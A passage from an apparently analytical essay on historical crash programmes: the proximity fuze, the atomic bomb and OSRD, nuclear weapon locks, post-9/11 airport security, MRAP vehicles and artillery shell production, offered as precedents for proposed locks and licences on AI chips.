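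Testing was also fast. At its peak the laboratory often fired and recovered more than 600 shells a day. Porter recalls that it took two days to examine a failed lot, telephone a change to the factory, build new fuzes, ship them to Washington and fire them. Chip designers cannot work this way because they wait months for each new wafer. The fuze team could learn from hundreds of failures in that time.

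Even so, tests missed some problems. The safety device in the smaller fuze that the British Navy needed failed because engineers had tested it at faster spins than British guns produced. Satisfactory fuzes reached the British in September 1943, about a year after the first production contract. The dry battery in the original American fuze could fail after three months in the South Pacific. A better battery was ready for trials in February 1942, but the fleet did not get it in this fuze until about May 1944. At the end of the war, new fuzes worked 70 to 80% of the time, and damp still ruined them in storage, according to the Naval Historical Center.

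### Making 22 million fuzes

The Navy had committed more than $50 million to production before anyone fired the fuze at a realistic target. It also paid for every fuze made to specification, whether or not it would work in service, so manufacturers carried little of the risk. Output grew from 500 a day in October 1942 to about 70,000 a day in the last months of the war, and the cost of each fuze fell from $732 to $18. Rowland and Boyd report that almost 2 million fuzes had been made by the end of 1943, but *APL and the VT Fuze* gives a figure of about 1.3 million.

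Tubes were the main bottleneck. In a 1944 letter, Tuve wrote that five companies had each designed tubes rugged enough for a working fuze, but most could not make them well in large numbers. One never got beyond laboratory production despite two years of expensive effort. Another reached only 4,000 a day, a third could not exceed 20,000 a day, and a fourth made two million tubes of such poor quality that the programme set them aside. Only Sylvania succeeded at the necessary scale, making nearly half a million a day by the end of the war. Porter notes that Sylvania's Roger Wise had made ease of mass production one of the tube's requirements. If the Navy had chosen a single supplier based on its prototype, it could easily have picked one of the others.

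The procurement contracts came to about $1 billion. The research contracts came to only $26.4 million, according to figures in Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020).

Many of the fuzes then sat in storage. Allied commanders feared that the enemy would recover a dud and copy it or learn to jam it, so at first they allowed the fuze to be used only over water. They later made an exception for defence against German flying bombs. A version small and simple enough for army artillery passed its tests in September 1943, but the Allies waited 15 months, until December 1944, to use it against ground troops. The secrecy worked, since Germany and Japan never developed an equivalent or a countermeasure.

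### Several routes to an atomic bomb

The atomic bomb programme made much greater use of backups. An atomic bomb needs material whose atoms split in a rapid chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which forms from uranium in a nuclear reactor.

In May 1942 scientists were considering five ways to produce these materials. Three would separate uranium-235, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, pushing the gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or bending a beam of uranium with magnets (the electromagnetic method). The other two would make plutonium in reactors, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale, so the programme's leaders proposed pilot plants for all five. If each method had an independent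 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The real chances were unknown and partly linked, but the calculation shows why an impatient government might pay for all five. The American government later backed several Covid-19 vaccines for the same reason.

The programme had abandoned centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and dropped heavy water soon afterwards. In 1944 it added thermal diffusion, a cheap method from Navy research that used heat to enrich uranium slightly. By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $512 million on gaseous diffusion, $478 million on the electromagnetic plant, $16 million on thermal diffusion and $390 million on the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. The three uranium methods began as alternatives, but the programme ended up using them in sequence. Thermal and gaseous diffusion partly enriched the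 uranium, and the electromagnetic plant finished enriching it for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the first test and for the Nagasaki bomb.

Parallel work also saved the plutonium bomb. Its designers had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors released too many stray neutrons, which would make the bomb blow itself apart before much of the material had reacted. They dropped the design that July, only a year before the first test, when Hanford was already under construction. The replacement, which a small group had been studying since 1943, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Without that design, the most expensive part of the plutonium programme would have produced material that nobody could use in a bomb.

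Scientists had done some of the essential physics before the crash programme. German chemists split uranium in 1938, and by 1939 physicists knew that a chain reaction might be possible. American government research then stayed small until October 1941, when President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, to proceed. The first bomb test came 45 months later, on 16 July 1945. But when Roosevelt made his decision, no one had yet produced a controlled chain reaction. Physicists in Chicago did so in December 1942. Gross and Sampat quote an early historian of the programme on the "telescoping of stages", in which engineers designed and built some of the huge production plants before they could learn anything from the pilot plants.

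### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

Both projects began under the National Defense Research Committee, which in June 1941 became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Under Bush, the OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. According to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, policymakers often invoke the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, but would learn more from the OSRD, which started the fission work and managed dozens of other programmes.

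The OSRD chose projects mainly by asking what the armed forces needed. For weapons, specialist sections turned a military problem into a proposal, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Contractors often began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The agency looked first for whoever could deliver good results fastest and treated cost as a tie-breaker. As a result, ten universities received 61.5% of its research money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23%.

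The OSRD's contracts paid for research rather than a promised result, since nobody could guarantee one. They also covered overheads, initially at 50% of labour costs for universities and 100% for companies. Several companies refused to sign contracts that gave the government control of the patents, so the OSRD let most of them keep their inventions in exchange for a free licence for military use.

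The OSRD typically signed short contracts, such as for six months, and extended them if the work was going well. This made it easier to stop a weak project without a fight over cancelling it. The agency also transferred successful projects to the military when they outgrew research. Fission went to the Army in May 1943 and the fuze to the Navy in December 1944.

Penicillin shows a disadvantage of backing rival methods. The OSRD paid for attempts to synthesise the drug while companies learned to grow it from mould. Some companies reportedly hesitated to build large plants because a synthetic version might make them worthless. The synthetic programme produced no usable method during the war, and the OSRD closed it once natural penicillin was plentiful.

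Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, find that the agency's spending helped create clusters of technology companies across the United States, with more start-ups and high-tech jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* gives the example of Route 128 outside Boston, the country's leading technology district before Silicon Valley.

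### Did urgency create these weapons?

Much of the record suggests that the war accelerated science already under way. James Conant, one of the OSRD's leaders, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis. Radar's principles were well known by 1940, and Alexander Fleming had reported penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929. The OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds for use against malaria and found an excellent treatment, chloroquine, too late for the war. Atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war, protected the troops instead. Plutonium comes closest to being an exception. Chemists first identified it in early 1941, and it was in a bomb four and a half years later.

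The proximity fuze is the best evidence that urgency can create new hardware. The idea was old and inventors held many patents on it, but nobody had built a fuze that could survive being fired from a gun. Howeth thinks a peacetime manufacturer would probably have called the components impossible. The war gave companies a reason to try, and the government paid for their failures. Yet German engineers had started years earlier and were still working on a proximity fuze when the war in Europe ended, so urgency was not enough by itself. The Americans also had a large electronics industry and an economy that was working normally. The war seems to have created the engineering effort, but that effort relied on existing physics.

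Gross and Sampat warn that nobody can say which features of the OSRD were essential, because no comparable war was fought without it and much of the evidence comes from people who took part. They also point out that the United States had a head start. Bush's committee began work almost 18 months before Pearl Harbor, and a complete fuze had worked in flight before the country entered the war.

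## Locks on nuclear weapons and scanners at airports

The Second World War programmes produced new ships, fuzes and bombs, but governments have also rushed to restrict the use of equipment already in service, as the proposed locks and licences on AI chips would do. In the 1960s the United States added coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe. After 11 September 2001 it installed explosives scanners for checked baggage and stronger cockpit doors on airliners. Engineers had a prototype lock and a certified scanner before the events that created demand for them, but both programmes still relied heavily on weaker substitutes.

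### The alarm over weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them for allied forces to use in a war. American law required the United States to keep possession of these weapons, but its armed forces had only recently taken charge of them. For years after World War II, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed, built and held custody of the weapons. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reports that the Defense Department did not gain full custody of the weapons at military storage sites until 14 years after the first nuclear test.

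The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the programme for Congress, was already uneasy. It discussed custody in a closed session on 2 February 1960. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* reports that a well-informed story about the meeting appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. Late that year, five members inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to a memo in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents at George Washington University.

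An account quoted on Columbia University's page about the locks describes what the visiting committee found in Germany and Turkey. Aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons stood ready to take off with foreign pilots in the cockpits, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told the visitors that if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he would shoot him. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advising the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

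Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, later called this "just a token custody", according to the transcript of the committee's *Executive Session* (1962). He worried less about a single reckless pilot than about sabotage or a colonels' revolt in an allied country with an unstable government.

### A switch designed for something else

The device that became the lock already existed. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces it to safety work at Sandia, which was responsible for the weapons' electrical systems. Sandia was fitting warheads with sensors that kept the firing circuit open until the weapon had been through the acceleration or fall of a real flight. These sensors could not work for demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand, so Sandia engineer Don Wilkes invented a switch that closed only when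 it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon.

Sandia staff described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the tour of the bases, he realised that the switch could also keep a weapon locked until somebody sent the code. So when the committee returned from Europe, Sandia already had, by luck, most of a solution to its problem. Stevens thinks luck was only part of the reason, because Sandia routinely built hardware to show that an idea was feasible long before any military user asked for it.

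Sandia was also learning how to modify weapons already in the field. From 1959 it ran an urgent programme to put the sensing devices into all warheads bound for Europe, partly through kits that military crews would install there. Stevens, who coordinated this work, recalls that Sandia chose a single device for most of the stockpile. That saved money, but it made the programme depend on one part, a piston that manufacturers had to machine to within 20 millionths of an inch. He credits a supplier's private method of coating moving parts with saving the programme. Some of Sandia's weapon designers disliked the programme because they had to explain to the armed forces why a finished weapon needed a safety correction.

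### Eighteen months to reach a decision

The committee sent its report to President Kennedy in early 1961 and recommended electronic devices to improve control of the weapons. Kennedy did not order a general programme until June 1962. During this time, officials were mostly deciding whether they wanted locks and what the locks should do.

Three high-level committees studied the question in 1961 and the following winter. According to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no hardware, on the grounds that guards and procedures were enough. On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked for urgent attention to the control of the weapons. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to the president in the National Security Archive, gave the preliminary answer that safeguards against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure were adequate. The engineers also lacked a specification.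 General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote that they needed to know how the device should perform, which weapons it would protect, how much time they had and who would hold the code.

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. This gave Kennedy strong leverage, because anyone who wanted the deployments to continue had a reason to accept the locks. But he gave up some of that leverage early. By 1 May 1962, when the general programme was still only a plan, he had decided to resume the deployments. Officials told the Joint Committee about the decision that day, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

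Kennedy attached a memo of 29 May by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to his order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in increasing order of difficulty. It might stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis, or make a weapon useless to an organised group that had seized it. He thought existing measures had partly achieved the first, and that the last would need further development. The available lock left "something to be desired", but it was good enough for a crash programme because "development quality" hardware existed and production could begin almost at once.

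The AEC estimated the time and cost of five versions of the programme, which the White House papers list as follows.

| Weapons covered | Planned completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
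| The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the last and largest option. It would take 26 months from his order, 14 months longer than protecting only the weapons that worried people most. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

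Even this plan did not provide the coded switch for every weapon. Engineers could fit it to most bombs and to longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take it would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The weapon would not work without this plug. The armed forces would keep the plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles and for 8-inch artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. The plan had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile. Wiesner described the combination locks as an interim measure until engineers developed something better.

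### Military objections

The armed forces feared that a lock could keep troops from using their own weapons. If an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, nobody could send the code. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that a device "hurried through" could in effect disarm American troops. The fear was reasonable at the time. Holifield replied that his committee had found the Americans at one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach their commander in Paris.

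By then the committee that had started the programme also had doubts. Holifield complained that the White House was going further than he had expected by including weapons on American ships, where no ally could seize them. His committee wrote to Kennedy to warn against putting locks on every type of weapon before anyone had experience operating the locks. He also reported that a recent inspection had found the weapons much more secure, with more attention to selecting and training the Americans who looked after them. These changes needed no new hardware and gave some protection before the locks arrived.

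Wiesner replied to the military that commanders at any level could hold the code. If necessary, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would then be exactly as ready for use as before. This made the lock easier to accept, but it also meant that installing one might add very little control. To judge how much control the president had gained, one would need a record of who held the codes as well as a count of locked weapons.

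The armed forces also objected to the name. Sandia had called the device a "prescribed action link", and the services insisted on "permissive action link", or PAL. According to Columbia University's page, they were eventually persuaded because locks would let them scatter weapons in a crisis, to protect them from attack or capture, and still control their use.

Some of their complaints were about the equipment. The first locks needed a separate controller, whose batteries and chargers were unreliable. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to work with the troops on the problems and report back so designers could fix them. Stevens writes that the engineers' presence eased some of the "extreme resentment" among officers who believed civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them, though he knew of people who were still resentful decades later.

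### The slow spread of the locks

The first installations were fast. Stevens reports that Air Force units guarding one type of missile had kits about seven months after the AEC released the money, which he calls a remarkable display of its emergency capability. He appears to date this to 1961, but according to Wiesner's memo of May 1962, production and installation had not yet begun, so the kits may have arrived in 1962. Either way, the seven months do not include the time spent inventing the switch and arguing over whether to use it.

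Some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but not on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which even the smallest of Wiesner's five programmes had included. The Joint Chiefs had to rely instead on ordering the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission.

On 22 March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of other work. In July 1964, a month before the planned completion date, the Pentagon sent the White House a modified schedule with requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966, according to a catalogue description of the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964). Some of the later requirements may have been for new weapons, but the schedule suggests the programme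 would still overrun by at least several months.

Some weapons went without PALs for much longer. In 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons had none. According to Columbia University's page, it took two more years to finish installing them, which was 14 years after Kennedy's order and about 16 after Wilkes's switch.

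Some weapons still lacked the coded switch when the work was finished. About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981, according to Columbia University, whose source is *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver's 1987 study with Peter Stein. An official list in the online library The President and the Bomb shows that the weapons with combination locks included the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and the 8-inch shell. The list must date from 1977 or later, because it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created that year. Wiesner had named all three weapons in 1962 as needing a stopgap, and at least 15 years later they had neither received the better device nor been retired.

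Weapons based in the United States got locks later still, because no ally could seize them. In August 1963 officials postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos, until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The Air Force had controls on its bombers and long-range missiles by 1976 or 1977. Columbia University's page repeats a well-known claim that the unlocking code at the silos was eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this. If the claim is true, it is an extreme case of a lock that was installed but had no effect.

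### How the locks improved

The earliest mechanical locks used three-digit codes. The first electromechanical model, for missiles, had a single four-digit code, which a soldier entered through a portable device plugged into the weapon. A later model for bombs let the crew enter the code from the cockpit. By the 1970s engineers had a lock that accepted several six-digit codes, some of which were only for training or for disabling the weapon. It let headquarters unlock a chosen group of weapons with one message.

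Longer codes were harder to guess. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so someone who could try one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. Six digits allow a million, which would take almost four months. Designers got more protection by limiting the number of attempts. If a lock with a six-digit code allows ten guesses before it disables the weapon, a thief guessing at random has one chance in 100,000 of opening it.

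A thief might also find the code by studying the lock. Wilkes's switch was noisy, and Sandia's engineers recognised that the sound might give the code away. They sent a prototype to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, who spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, was not satisfied and eventually found a way to pick it. A short test by capable outsiders had missed a flaw that an insider could find with more time, and a government that has to approve a lock in a hurry could miss one in the same way.

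The hardest attack to stop was bypassing the lock. The first PALs were attached to the weapon's circuits, and a skilled person could have wired around them. Designers then buried the lock deep inside the weapon, and later added a protective skin that ruined the weapon if anyone pierced it. Stein and Feaver date the start of this work to 1961, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and say researchers had shown by 1964 that the approach would work.

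Stevens explains why this took so long to reach the troops. The 1962 order urgently requested advanced locks, and the end of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 freed skilled people to work on them. But nobody had defined the threats the locks should withstand, so the engineers had no specification to test against. Sandia set up a separate group to attack its own designs and hired two outside organisations to do the same. The advanced designs were finished by about 1965, and Sandia shelved them until there was a customer. They went into service mainly with new weapons, such as the Lance missile of the 1970s. Urgency had produced the research in about three years, but it did not lead the armed forces to replace locks they already considered adequate.

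### Baggage scanners after 11 September

The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, signed on 19 November 2001, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and required explosives detection systems to screen every checked bag by 31 December 2002. That left a little over 13 months to equip more than 400 airports.

Congress had in mind a scanner about the size of a minivan. It X-rays a bag from many angles, like a hospital CT scanner, to find material with the density of an explosive. The government had certified the first model in 1994, so this programme also started with a finished design. But only two companies, InVision and L-3, made certified scanners, and demand had been small. American airports had fewer than 200 at the time of the attacks, while early official estimates of the need exceeded 2,000. Each scanner cost about $1 million, and many airports would have to strengthen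 floors and rebuild conveyor belts to use them properly.

In 2002 the TSA reduced its target to about 1,100 scanners and made up the difference with trace detectors. A screener wipes a bag with a swab, and the machine tests the swab for traces of explosive. Trace detectors are small and cheap and need no building work, but they are slow and depend on the screener to wipe the right places. The TSA counted them as explosives detection systems, which helped it meet the legal requirement.

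Congress also softened the deadline in the Homeland Security Act of November 2002, which let the TSA give individual airports up to another year if they checked bags some other way in the meantime. The alternatives included dogs, hand searches and matching each bag to a passenger on the flight, though bag matching does nothing to stop a suicide bomber. At the end of 2002 the TSA announced that it was screening all checked baggage, which was true only if these methods counted as screening.

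The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2005 that the TSA had installed about 1,200 scanners and 6,000 trace detectors by September 2004. By official estimates, a free-standing scanner could check about 180 bags an hour and a trace detector about 36. At those rates, the trace detectors together could check as many bags as the scanners. They did less of the screening than this suggests, because screeners also used them to recheck bags that a scanner had flagged. Even so, the TSA could not have come close to meeting its deadline with scanners alone.

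The hurried installations were expensive to run. The TSA put many machines in airport lobbies, where staff had to lift each bag on and off by hand. A scanner built into the conveyor system could handle more than twice as many bags. The GAO reported a TSA estimate that rebuilding the systems at nine large airports would cut the number of baggage screeners and supervisors from 6,645 to 1,477, save $1.3 billion over seven years, and pay for itself in just over a year. In 2006 the TSA expected that, at the current rate of spending, it would take until about 2024 for all airports to have the best arrangement.

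The rush also weakened control over spending. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2004 that the TSA had paid Boeing, which managed the installation, at least $49 million in excess profit.

The deadline was not necessarily a mistake. Before the attacks, airlines screened only a small share of checked bags for explosives, so a slow check of nearly every bag was a large improvement. The TSA could probably have avoided some of the cost by choosing the conveyor systems first at the largest airports and using trace detectors there for another year or two. That would have meant buying fewer scanners for the lobbies, but the deadline Congress set only required machines to be in place, wherever they were in the airport.

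### Cockpit doors

Airlines installed the stronger cockpit doors that regulators wanted, and did so on time. In the weeks after the attacks, they added bars and bolts to the existing doors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed this by temporarily relaxing its rules for approving changes to aircraft. In January 2002 it set a standard for permanent doors that could resist bullets and forced entry, and gave airlines until 9 April 2003 to install them. By that date, airlines had replaced the doors on several thousand American airliners.

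Securing cockpit doors was much easier than scanning baggage. A door has a simple function that engineers can test by shooting at it and ramming it. Manufacturers could design one for each type of aircraft and make many copies, and mechanics could fit it during a short stop in a hangar. Airports did not need rebuilding, and no new workforce had to operate the doors. Unlike the combination locks on nuclear weapons, the temporary bolts also had an expiry date, because the FAA's relaxation of the rules ended on the day the permanent doors were due.

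The doors did carry a risk similar to the one that worried Lemnitzer. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

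## Mine-resistant trucks and artillery shells

Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons about 18 months after members of Congress returned from Europe alarmed. During the Iraq War, the Pentagon took more than two years to act on an urgent request for mine-resistant trucks. Once it did, manufacturers were delivering more than 1,000 a month before the end of that year. The US Army moved faster on artillery shells, ordering a large new plant within nine months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but by March 2026 the plant had not made any usable parts.

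### Two years to decide on the trucks

Insurgents in Iraq fought mainly with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs often hidden in or beside roads. IEDs caused about 75% of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The Humvee, the army's standard light truck, was low, light and flat-bottomed, so it took the full force of an explosion underneath. A mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) has a V-shaped armoured hull that deflects the blast to the sides.

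Rhodesia and South Africa had developed mine-resistant vehicles decades earlier, and the American armed forces knew about them. The DoD Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) attributes 70% of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60% in Somalia to mines. A 1994 official report on Somalia called the Humvee a death trap if it hit an anti-tank mine, even with a protection kit, and recommended that the Army draw up requirements for mine-resistant trucks. The Army bought only a few, for Bosnia and Kosovo, and in 2001 it stopped an attempt to buy more.

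On 17 February 2005 Dennis Hejlik, a Marine general in Iraq, sent an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. The Marines' purchasing office had seen a draft and already found nine possible manufacturers. A working group then prepared a paper whose latest surviving version recommended buying a limited number at once. But in June the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with an armoured version, the M1114, which was already in production. In August the office handling Hejlik's request stopped working on it. Nobody had formally rejected it, and it stayed open in a tracking system until an IT specialist closed it in November 2006.

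The armoured Humvee was a reasonable first step, because it was the fastest way to get better protection and most bombs at the time hit vehicles from the side. Officers also worried about the cost of MRAPs and the reliability of the few already in Iraq. Hejlik later said he had expected the new vehicles within two to five years, though the inspector general pointed out that Hejlik had marked the request as urgent and top priority. The mistake was to stop discussing MRAPs once the Humvee had been chosen as a stopgap. The former head of the Marine Corps told the auditors that he had never meant to rule MRAPs out. In the summer of 2006 the insurgents responded to the better-armoured Humvees by attacking more often from underneath, where the M1114 was still weak.

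*Gayl MRAP Procurement Case Study 2007* lists further requests from commanders in May, July and September 2006. The first two went to the Joint Staff, which serves all the armed forces, and led to a joint programme. In January 2007 the Marines signed contracts with nine manufacturers. On 2 May, more than 26 months after Hejlik's request, the defense secretary, Robert Gates, made MRAPs the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority. Gates later wrote that he had learned of the vehicles from a newspaper article that April.

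### Seven months to 1,000 trucks a month

The Marines bought vehicles that companies had already developed, and kept requirements to a minimum. They knew that no single company could make enough, so they awarded nine contracts. Each allowed for up to 4,100 vehicles a year but committed the government to buying only four, for testing. The Marines dropped one company that could not deliver its test vehicles in time and another whose vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. Five manufacturers eventually received nearly all the orders, and four of them had long experience of making military or commercial vehicles in large numbers.

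Gates also gave MRAPs the top priority rating, DX. Armour steel and heavy tyres could still have run short, so the Pentagon paid suppliers to expand production of both. The Army waived a rule that the armour steel it bought had to come from the United States or Canada. Several manufacturers spent heavily on steel and factory preparations before they had orders.

Testing overlapped with production from the beginning. The Marines began blast and driving tests on the first vehicles in March 2007, and ordered 395 more from five of the companies while the tests continued. Later rounds used larger threats and longer drives. Trials with troops did not begin until around the end of the year, by which time the Marines had ordered thousands of vehicles. When GAO finished its review in May 2008, manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles, and one company's vehicles had still not completed the trials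 with troops.

GAO's monthly figures show how quickly production grew. The last column adds each month's deliveries to the earlier ones.

| Month | Planned | Delivered | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 74 | 64 | 141 |
| June | 90 | 72 | 213 |
| July | 154 | 161 | 374 |
| August | 199 | 183 | 557 |
| September | 269 | 314 | 871 |
| October | 418 | 453 | 1,324 |
| November | 929 | 842 | 2,166 |
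| December | 1,076 | 1,189 | 3,355 |
| January 2008 | 1,265 | 929 | 4,284 |
| February | 1,293 | 1,428 | 5,712 |
| March | 1,097 | 1,285 | 6,997 |
| April | 1,100 | 1,042 | 8,039 |
| May | 1,068 | 1,082 | 9,121 |

The shortfall in January came from missing parts at two manufacturers, which caught up over the next two months.

Delivered trucks could not be used until a Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, installed radios, navigation equipment and jammers to block remote-controlled bombs. Because there were five main manufacturers and several armed services, the centre had to work out 27 different layouts. The first ten vehicles waited an average of almost 14 days and then took another 14 to fit out. By March 2008 the whole process took less than ten days, including less than two for installation. The centre also had trouble with trucks arriving in bunches at the end of each month, until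 the programme office asked for weekly deliveries.

Because of this work and the journey to Iraq, far fewer trucks were in service than had been built. The Pentagon had hoped to have 3,500 in Iraq by the end of 2007 but expected to miss that goal, according to Defense News' *30 Years*. Manufacturers had delivered only 3,355 by then. About 6,600 were in service by the time of GAO's July 2008 report. By July 2009, 13,848 of the 16,204 built were in service, according to a later GAO summary reprinted by DefenceTalk.

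### Defects and the dispute over lives saved

Most of the trucks protected their crews in the first blast tests, but the driving tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles. The details are classified. Some faults limited the missions a truck could perform, and GAO warned that correcting them might mean retrofitting thousands of vehicles already delivered. The Marines had also ordered 110 trucks, less than 1% of the orders, from two companies whose vehicles proved unfit for use as MRAPs. This was a small loss for a programme that bought trucks before it had finished testing them.

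The larger problem was the variety of designs. Mechanics had to learn at least five, many with parts that only one company made. The Pentagon had assumed that it would need a small number of trucks for a short time, so the first contracts provided one company technician for every ten vehicles. That arrangement became impractical for a fleet of more than 15,000 trucks expected to last 15 years. The trucks were also too heavy for many roads in Afghanistan, and in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter model.

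GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) reports that Congress had provided about $22.7 billion for more than 16,000 MRAPs by October 2009, or about $1.4 million each. GAO's 2008 report puts the approved upper estimate for development and production at almost $29 billion. The government may have overpaid. Military Periscope's *Audit Discovers Flaws In Marine MRAP Purchase* (2009) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the Marines for failing to secure fair prices.

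Officials credited the trucks with saving many lives. The inspector general, citing experience in Iraq, said a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee. Commanders did not assign vehicles to routes at random, which weakens this comparison. Violence in Iraq was also falling sharply as the trucks arrived, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued from Army casualty records that MRAPs had saved few lives compared with cheaper vehicles with medium armour. Defenders of the programme replied that those records could not isolate the effect of the vehicle. Blast tests and the design of the hull make some benefit very likely, but its size is uncertain.

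The same uncertainty affects estimates of the harm the delay caused. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, concluded that hundreds of Marines had been killed or injured because of the delay and blamed "gross mismanagement", according to 6abc's *Study* (2008). The Marine Corps dismissed his study as a personal opinion at odds with the facts, CBS News reported. The inspector general later confirmed much of Gayl's account of how the request stalled, but found no criminal negligence.

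Manufacturers delivered their first 1,169 trucks, the number Hejlik wanted, about nine months after the contracts of January 2007. At roughly that pace, if the Marines had signed similar contracts in the summer of 2005, when they bought armoured Humvees instead, they could have had most of those trucks by the spring of 2006, just before the attacks from underneath increased. Production might have grown more slowly without the top priority rating, but the Marines had found nine possible suppliers by December 2004.

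### The shell targets

The 155 mm shell is the US Army's standard artillery round. In early 2022 the United States made about 14,000 a month, just enough to replace what the Army and Marines fired in training, according to Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025). Ukraine could fire a month's output in a few days. The United States has since given Ukraine more than three million shells.

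The first increase was fairly easy. Existing plants added shifts and the Army invested in their suppliers, which raised output to 30,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army and industry partners mobilize to boost US artillery production*. The next targets were much higher. The Army had been planning for 80,000 a month by 2025 when William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, announced in 2023 that it was on track for 100,000, as Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reports. The Army missed all the intermediate targets it set in early 2024, which are listed in The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*.

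| Due date | Monthly target | Reported monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 60,000 | About 40,000 in late 2024 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | About 40,000 in July 2025 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | Target missed |
| Spring 2026 (revised) | 100,000 | 36,000 in March 2026 |

For much of this time, officials thought they were close to their target. In June 2025, the general in charge expected to reach 100,000 shells a month just a few months late, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). But output had already been stuck at 40,000 a month for almost a year, as Minadeo reported that July in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025).

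In July 2026 the inspector general of the Department of War (DoW), as the Pentagon is now also called, published a review of the whole effort, *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). It gives the latest official count, 36,000 shells a month in March. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Output had grown about two and a half times, but since the end of 2024 it had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

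### Where shell production got stuck

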